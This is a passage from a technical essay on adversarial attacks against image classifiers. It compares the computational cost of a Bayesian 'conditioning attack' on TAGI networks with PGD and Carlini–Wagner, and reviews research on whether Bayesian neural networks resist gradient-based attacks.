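The bracket is the same for every weight that receives the value, so the software can compute it once. The attack doesn't change the weights, so the software can also square the mean weights once and keep the results. Each weight then needs two multiplications for the forward variances and one for the backward variances:

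| Multiplications | Ordinary network | TAGI network |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, means | nm | nm |
| Forward, variances | none | 2nm |
| Backward, means or derivatives | nm | nm |
| Backward, variances | none | nm |
| Total | 2nm | 5nm |

One round of the conditioning attack takes about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as one gradient step. If the software squares the weights again in each direction, the ratio rises to 3.5 for a fully connected layer but hardly changes for a convolutional layer, because a convolutional layer applies each weight at many positions in the image.

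The published layer sizes imply about 4.7 million multiplications for one forward computation through Nguyen and Goulet's MNIST network and 12.4 million through their CIFAR-10 network. At the maximum number of passes, the totals for one MNIST image are

| Attack | Passes | Multiplications | Equivalent ordinary passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 100 | 2.3 billion | 250 |
| PGD | 300 | 2.8 billion | 300 |
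| Carlini–Wagner or EAD | 2,700 | 25 billion | 2,700 |

The threefold advantage over PGD in number of passes almost disappears. The advantage over Carlini–Wagner and EAD shrinks from 27-fold to about 11-fold, and what remains comes entirely from the nine-round search those two attacks run.

An attacker could avoid most of the extra arithmetic by computing the output variances once and reusing them. The first conditioning round is a gradient step whose loss and length depend on those variances, so every later round could then be an ordinary pass. In the 784-pixel example, this would change the result very little, because the equivalent step size fell by only about 3% over 100 updates. In a deep network, the variances also change when ReLU units switch on or off, so the images would differ somewhat from those of the published attack.

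TAGI roughly doubles memory use because it stores a variance for each weight and bias. A layer from 784 pixels to 800 units has 628,000 weights and biases, which take up 2.5 megabytes at 32-bit precision, or 5 megabytes with their variances. Goulet and colleagues also list the covariances between successive layers among the quantities that TAGI stores. This layer has 627,200 of them, and they differ from image to image, so storing them for a large batch would take far more memory than storing the weights. The software can instead recompute each covariance from a variance, a slope and a weight.

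### The price of full covariances

Keeping the covariance of every pair of units in a layer takes much more computation than keeping only the variances. Even with exact weights, computing the m × m covariance matrix for one layer from the n × n matrix for the previous one takes about nm(n + m) multiplications. For the layer with 784 inputs and 800 outputs, this is 993 million, nearly 1,600 times as many as an ordinary forward computation.

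Convolutional layers make the memory problem worse because they have many units. The first layer of Nguyen and Goulet's MNIST network has 23,328 units, and its full covariance matrix would take 2.2 gigabytes for a single image. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 32,768 units and would need 4.3 gigabytes.

But an attack doesn't need those matrices if the weights are exact. A false label in TAGI's tree of classes sets targets for only four outputs. One forward and four backward computations give the rows of the Jacobian for those outputs, and the damped Gauss–Newton formula then needs only these rows and the inverse of a 4 × 4 matrix. The total is about 5nm multiplications per layer, the same as for TAGI's diagonal update with uncertain weights, but the result includes the correlations that TAGI drops. This shortcut works as long as each round starts with independent pixels of equal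 variance, as in the iterated Kalman filter, and diagonal covariances then save the attacker very little computation.

### Measured running times

The only running time in the 2022 paper relevant to the attack is 18 seconds for 100 rounds of the one-dimensional optimisation test. This can't be scaled up to estimate the time for an image. In Nguyen and Goulet's published algorithm for this test, each round also updates the network's weights on the training data, so the 18 seconds include learning the function as well as searching for its extremes.

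In their 2021 study of convolutional networks, Nguyen and Goulet reported that TAGI took roughly ten times as long as backpropagation to train the same network, and said their implementation was not yet optimised. With large batches, TAGI needs about 7nm multiplications per training image and backpropagation needs about 3nm, by a count like the one above, so most of the tenfold gap probably came from the unoptimised implementation.

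The software has since improved. Nguyen and colleagues wrote custom routines for CPUs and GPUs, and they describe the running times of their 2026 library as "competitive". Amirkhanian and Huber could have provided an outside comparison, but they left TAGI out of their table of training times. On Windows, they could run it only in a virtual machine, which slowed it down too much for a fair test. The virtual machine should no longer be necessary, since *pytagi 0.2.1* on PyPI has builds for Windows, Linux and macOS.

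In *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)*, Herbrich, Schlosser and colleagues (2026) use a related method to train Bayesian networks, passing closed-form Gaussian messages in one forward and one backward sweep per example. They found that it remained computationally viable, with no changes to the algorithm, when they made the network 23 times larger.

None of these results comes from timing an attack. Training updates weights using batches of different images, while an attack updates pixels by repeating its calculation on the same image, and each round must finish before the next can start.

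For networks this small, the number of multiplications may not predict which attack is faster. When indepth.dev trained a small MNIST model, an epoch took 4.4 seconds on an ordinary processor and 6.5 seconds on a graphics card. Dispatching operations and moving data can take longer than the arithmetic, which could favour an attack with fewer, heavier passes. However, the attack of Tondi and colleagues needed only 12 iterations per MNIST image but still took 46 seconds.

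### Tuning

The 2,700 passes for Carlini–Wagner include tuning, because its nine search rounds choose the penalty constant separately for each image. Nguyen and Goulet also tuned the conditioning attack, choosing σ_X by experiment, but its count of 100 passes excludes that work.

Suppose an attacker tries all 25 combinations of five σ_X values and five σ_V values, running 100 rounds on each of 100 spare images. That takes 250,000 rounds, equivalent to 625,000 ordinary passes. The attack itself uses 250 passes per image. Tuning adds about 63 passes per image if the attacker then attacks 10,000 images, but 625 if they attack 1,000, which is more than the attack itself uses.

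The tester has to tune PGD's step size and usually fixes the distortion limit in advance. Trying five step sizes on the same 100 images would take 150,000 passes. Carlini–Wagner needs a learning rate, and EAD also needs a value for β. Newer gradient attacks such as AutoPGD and AutoAttack need little or no tuning, so the conditioning attack's few settings are an advantage mainly over older attacks.

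Finding a good σ_V can take longer than inferring the weights, as it did on all nine regression datasets on which Goulet and colleagues trained TAGI. On the largest, with 41,157 training examples, finding σ_V took 53.5 seconds and inferring the weights took 39. These are also training times, but the attack needs a σ_V too, and there is no established rule for choosing it.

Copying the observation variance from training is also unsafe. The MNIST training example on *cuTAGI*'s GitHub page sets it to 1 by hand. With σ_V = 1 and σ_X = 0.03, the label in the 784-pixel example flips only at update 99 of a maximum of 100.

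### Preparing the network

The conditioning attack needs a network in TAGI form. If the target is already in that form, it needs no preparation. Otherwise, the attacker could train a TAGI network from scratch, but 50 epochs on the 60,000 MNIST training images would take as much arithmetic as about 10 million ordinary passes. Spread over 10,000 attacked images, that is about 1,000 passes per image, four times the computation of the attack itself. Training would also produce a different network, and an image that fools it may not fool the target.

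Loading the original network's weights with zero variance is a better option. It takes almost no time, and it removes the term with σ_w², so a round takes 4nm multiplications instead of 5nm. Only the ratio of σ_X to σ_V matters, so the attacker has one setting to tune instead of two. But settings that worked on a TAGI-trained network may now be too strong, because uncertainty in the weights no longer shortens the steps.

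A few technical problems remain:

- Most classifiers have one score per class instead of a tree of classes. An attacker can remove the softmax and observe the difference between the target's score and a rival's. This difference is itself a weighted sum, whose weights are those of the target minus those of the rival. The attacker still has to decide how large a difference to declare, which is hard to do in advance because networks differ in the scale of their scores.
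- TAGI's layer rule divides by the variance of each hidden unit. With exact weights, that variance is zero if all the units feeding it are switched off. Giving each bias a tiny variance avoids dividing by zero.
- The library has to support every layer. GitHub's page lists average pooling but not max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region, and Nguyen and colleagues leave attention for a later version. The attack therefore can't yet run on a standard transformer with this library.

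An attacker could avoid the last problem by writing the attack in PyTorch. For fully connected and convolutional layers with exact weights, computing the variances takes only a second forward computation with the squared weights. PyTorch can compute the rest by backpropagation, which the attack was meant to replace.

### What a fair timing would record

A fair timing comparison would use the same network, images, hardware and numerical precision for every attack. For each image, it would record the passes and seconds until the label first changes and until the attack returns its final image, along with the distortion at both points. It must also include the full running time for images on which the attack fails. The main result should be the time each attack takes to reach a given success rate within a given distortion limit. Peak memory, tuning time and preparation time should be reported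 separately, because their share of the resources used depends on how many images the attacker has.

Timing gradient descent with the conditioning attack's loss and step lengths as well would show how much time the variances take.

*Closed-form predictive coding via hierarchical Gaussian filters* (2026) gives a procedure that could be used to time the attacks. It times another closed-form Gaussian method and an ordinary network on single examples, using 100 timed trials after 20 warm-up trials, and on an epoch of 10,000 images. With two layers, the closed-form method took 0.34 to 1.10 seconds for the epoch, and the ordinary network 0.08 to 0.14 seconds. But the ordinary network processed 64 images at a time and the closed-form method only one, so the gap reflects batching as well as the methods. Timings of attacks should therefore report single images and equal-sized batches separately.

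## Whether inference helps where gradients are weak

An attack that needed no gradients would be most useful against networks whose gradients carry little information. For a few years, Bayesian neural networks seemed to be such networks. They usually predict by averaging the outputs of many networks, each with its own weights drawn from the posterior, and there is a mathematical argument that the gradients of those networks cancel out. The argument is relevant to the conditioning attack because the networks that Nguyen and Goulet attacked are Bayesian.

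### Why averaged gradients might vanish

*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that real images fill only a thin slice, called the data manifold, of the space of possible images. In MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are always black, so the manifold doesn't extend along those pixels' dimensions.

If a network gives the right output everywhere on the data manifold, only a perturbation that leads off the manifold can cause an error. The training data don't determine what the network does off it. Bortolussi and colleagues prove that for any infinitely wide network that fits the data, another fits equally well and has the opposite gradient perpendicular to the manifold. If the posterior gives both networks the same weight, these gradients cancel when averaged.

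A network with two input pixels and the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows the effect. If the second pixel is black (0) in every training image, the data determine w₁ but leave w₂ at its prior, say with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. One sampled network might have w₂ = +3 and another w₂ = −3. Brightening the second pixel changes the output of both networks, but the slope averaged over the prior is 0.

In 2020, the group could only conjecture that the posterior balances opposite gradients in this way. The later proof uses a known result: with independent Gaussian priors on the weights, a Bayesian network becomes a Gaussian process as its layers grow infinitely wide. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. After training on inputs x₁ to x_N, its mean prediction is

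m(x) = c₁ · K(x, x₁) + … + c_N · K(x, x_N)

The constants c depend on the training data, and K measures how similar two inputs are. For a fully connected network, moving x affects K only through the dot products x·x and x·xᵢ. A small step in direction v changes these in proportion to v·x and v·xᵢ. If the manifold is a flat subspace and v is perpendicular to it, v·x and v·xᵢ are both zero, so the mean prediction has no slope in direction v.

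The proof therefore requires infinite width, the exact posterior and a flat manifold. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the result to hold approximately on curved manifolds, because for many kernels K only nearby training points influence a prediction. The slope perpendicular to the manifold is zero for any amount of training data, but the network also needs enough data to be accurate along the manifold. Only the gradient averaged over the posterior is zero, so a single network drawn from the posterior can still be easy to fool. A zero slope at the original image also doesn't rule out an adversarial example a short distance away.

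To test the theory, the researchers trained networks on points along a line in a plane and measured the average slope perpendicular to the line:

| Hidden units | Bayesian network, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.056 | 0.434 |
| 64 | 0.061 | 0.261 |
| 512 | 0.013 | 0.123 |

The slope along the line stayed near 1.2 for the Bayesian networks and 1.5 for the ordinary ones. The averaged gradient was therefore much smaller off the manifold but not zero, and extra width also helped ordinary networks.

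They then attacked MNIST classifiers with 512 hidden units, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. PGD failed on 86% of images when the weights were sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. It failed on 51% with variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, and on 33% with ordinary training. The most robust network was also the least accurate on unaltered images, at 91% compared with 98% for the ordinarily trained network.

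### Searching without gradients

If gradients mislead an attacker, a search that doesn't use them should do better. Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2020), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, tried three alternatives to ordinary PGD:

- A genetic algorithm starts with random perturbations and queries the network on each. It keeps the ones that raise the loss most, combines and mutates them, and repeats.
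- A zeroth-order attack estimates the gradient by querying the network at nearby points, then runs PGD with the estimate.
- A surrogate attack trains an ordinary network to imitate the Bayesian one and runs PGD on the imitation.

The targets were fully connected networks trained with five inference methods. The MNIST networks had one hidden layer of 128 to 2,048 units. The networks for Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing, had two layers of 512 to 2,048 units. The distortion limits were 0.1 and 0.05 per pixel. Each accuracy estimate used 500 test images.

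The genetic algorithm did best against networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, improving on PGD by up to 40% on MNIST and up to 30% on Fashion-MNIST. Against networks trained with the other four inference methods, it also beat PGD on MNIST, but PGD was slightly better on Fashion-MNIST. PGD worked better when the approximation to the posterior was cruder. Under PGD on MNIST, networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo still classified about 95% of images correctly, while accuracy fell to about 10% for networks trained with the crudest method.

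This pattern fits the theory, but PGD ran for only five iterations with one restart. Yuan and colleagues also averaged the gradients of the sampled networks, which later turned out to be a poor way to attack a Bayesian network. Some of the genetic algorithm's advantage may therefore come from a weak baseline. The zeroth-order attack did no better than PGD on the networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so avoiding backpropagation did not by itself improve the attack.

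### The errors behind the apparent robustness

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues checked the public code behind several claims that Bayesian neural networks are robust, including those of Bortolussi and colleagues. They found three errors in that group's attacks.

The first was to average the sampled networks' gradients instead of taking the gradient of the loss of their average prediction. Suppose there are two classes and two sampled networks, one giving the correct label a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. The second network is already fooled, so the attacker should work on the first network. But the cross-entropy loss changes with a network's score in proportion to 1 minus the probability it gives the correct label, so averaging the gradients gives the fooled network nine times as much influence as the other. The loss of the average prediction also weights each network's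 gradient by that probability, which gives the two networks equal influence.

The second error was numerical. The scores before softmax were so large that the gradient was computed as zero for many images, much as with defensive distillation.

The third was to apply softmax twice. A Bayesian network usually outputs averaged probabilities, but standard attack software is written for raw scores and applies softmax to them. If the network gives one of ten classes all the probability, its output is one 1 and nine 0s. A second softmax turns the 1 into 0.23 and each 0 into 0.085, which weakens the signal the attack follows.

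After correcting these errors, Feng and colleagues attacked the MNIST networks with 40 steps of PGD, changing each pixel by at most 0.3. The group had reported 97.0% accuracy under PGD with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 93.8% with variational inference, but the corrected figures were 2.2% and 0.07%.

Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks and attacked them with the same 40-step PGD, using ten posterior samples per step. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack. The limits were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10:

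| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.3% → 0.6% | 92.3% → 6.7% | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4% → 0.5% | 93.0% → 5.4% | 94.1% → 4.2% |
| Variational inference on weights | 99.2% → 0.6% | 92.6% → 5.5% | 94.8% → 5.3% |
| Variational inference on functions | 99.3% → 0.6% | 92.6% → 5.5% | 93.5% → 5.2% |
| Ordinary training | 99.3% → 1.1% | 92.3% → 8.0% | 93.5% → 4.7% |

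The Bayesian networks were no harder to fool than the ordinary ones, and there was no significant difference at smaller distortion limits. Gradients therefore carried plenty of information in practice. Feng and colleagues don't dispute the theorem about infinitely wide networks, but they do dispute its relevance to real ones. Their network for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had only about 100,000 parameters because larger ones need a supercomputer. Wide networks with near-exact posteriors thus remain untested.

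A Bayesian network could still protect its user by flagging altered images as uncertain. To test this, the researchers ran 40 steps of PGD to fool the network and 40 more to lower its uncertainty. They scored detection on an equal mix of clean and altered images, where random flagging scores 50% and the worst possible detector scores 12.5%. On MNIST, dropout scored 27%, variational inference on functions 18%, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo 60%, slightly better than random. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored only 41% on Fashion-MNIST. The conditioning attack has no equivalent stage for lowering uncertainty, because it targets only the mean outputs.

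### Attacks on Bayesian models since then

Newer attacks use gradients designed for Bayesian models. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, move a model's average prediction towards a chosen target by following

gradient = 2 × (average prediction − target) × (gradient of the average prediction)

They estimate the two factors from separate random samples of the weights, so that the product is right on average. A second attack changes the whole predictive distribution, including its spread.

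In one test, a small Bayesian network rated wine from 11 chemical measurements. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.7 raised the predicted probability that a wine scores above 7.5 from nearly zero to more than 0.9. In another test, a variational network trained on MNIST was much less certain about pictures of letters than about digits, but perturbations with an L2 norm of 0.5 nearly removed the difference. These networks had hidden layers of only three and ten units, so their vulnerability is not evidence against a theorem about infinitely wide networks. The tests do show that an attacker can use gradient descent to manipulate a Bayesian model's uncertainty.

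By October 2025, researchers had turned to defences. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, write that the robustness of Bayesian models "is not guaranteed" and propose two ways to add it. The first trains the model on a distribution of possible attacks. The second resembles the conditioning attack in reverse, treating the altered image as the observation and inferring what the original might have been. In its simplest form, this second defence needs access to the whole training set for every prediction.

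Weak gradients have also made classifiers other than Bayesian networks look more robust than they are. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) examines classifiers that run an optimisation loop on each input before labelling it. The loop shrinks the gradient so much that PGD fails, but an attack that replaces the loop's derivative with an approximation still finds adversarial examples.

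### Where the conditioning attack would stall

Vanishing gradients would still hinder the conditioning attack. The false label affects each pixel through the derivatives of the network with mean weights, as the comparison with backpropagation showed. Where such a derivative is zero, the pixel's covariance with the output is also zero, so the pixel doesn't move.

In the two-pixel network, let w₁ be exactly 2 and let w₂ have mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The pixels are at 0.5 and 0, the target output is 1.5, and σ_X = σ_V = 0.1. The output has mean 1.0, and its variance with observation noise is 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.14. The middle term comes from the uncertain weight. The update is

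change in first pixel = (0.02 / 0.14) × 0.5 = 0.071

change in second pixel = (0 / 0.14) × 0.5 = 0

If w₂ were known to be 0, the first pixel would move by 0.2. The uncertainty in w₂ shortens the step but doesn't change its direction.

Small but accurate gradients are also a problem. If w₂ is known to be 0 and w₁ is 0.02 instead of 2, the output starts at 0.01, so the residual grows to 1.49. The first pixel still moves by only 0.03, because the observation noise now dominates the variance. PGD with a rescaled gradient would take a full-length step.

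A gradient attack can even find a direction that the conditioning attack misses. Suppose the sign of the output decides between two classes, and the output's mean is 0.5. With the second pixel at 0, TAGI's formula gives the predicted class a probability of 93%. Raising that pixel to 0.3 leaves the mean unchanged but adds 3² × 0.3² = 0.81 to the variance, and the probability falls to 70%. The label doesn't change here, but with more classes it could. The slope of this probability is zero when the pixel is exactly black, but a gradient attack can follow the slope if it starts from a slightly brighter value. A genetic search can also find this direction. The conditioning attack never moves the pixel because the mean of w₂ is zero.

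### Mean weights and averaged networks

Gradients at the mean weights can differ from gradients averaged over sampled networks, so the two kinds of attack may fail on different images. Training a TAGI network doesn't update a weight attached to a pixel that is always 0, so the weight keeps its random starting mean, which is usually not zero. The cancellation in the theorem therefore need not occur, and the conditioning attack can use the pixel. Nguyen and Goulet's error rates of over 99% under attack suggest that gradients at the mean weights were informative in their networks, so their experiment doesn't test the attack where gradients are weak.

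For networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, mean weights can be a bad summary. Take a network with one input x and two hidden ReLU units that computes

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

Swapping the two hidden units leaves the function unchanged, but averaging the original and swapped weights makes every weight zero. The conditioning attack would then stall, even though both networks and their average prediction have a slope of 1.

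An attacker can avoid this by combining the sampled networks into one large network whose last layer averages their outputs. Each sampled weight is then exact. The conditioning attack on this network follows the gradient of the average output, much like the 2025 attack on average predictions.

### A test on networks with weak gradients

No one appears to have tried the conditioning attack on networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo or variational inference. A test could start with MNIST networks of several widths, trained with each of these methods and with TAGI. It would compare five attacks on the same images: the conditioning attack on the mean weights, the conditioning attack on the joined samples, PGD on the loss of the average prediction, PGD with averaged gradients, and the genetic algorithm. Scoring would use the average prediction of fresh posterior samples, so that no attack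 gains by fitting the particular networks it used. For TAGI networks, these samples would come from the Gaussian weight distributions.

After ruling out rounding errors and a double softmax, the tester should also record the size of the averaged gradient for each image. The informative images are those where this gradient is close to zero but the genetic algorithm still succeeds, because an adversarial example exists and the gradient doesn't lead to it. The derivation predicts that the conditioning attack on the joined samples will fail on most of these images. The attack on the mean weights could succeed on some, because it follows a different gradient. The tester would also run PGD on the mean weights to find out whether the variances contribute to those successes.
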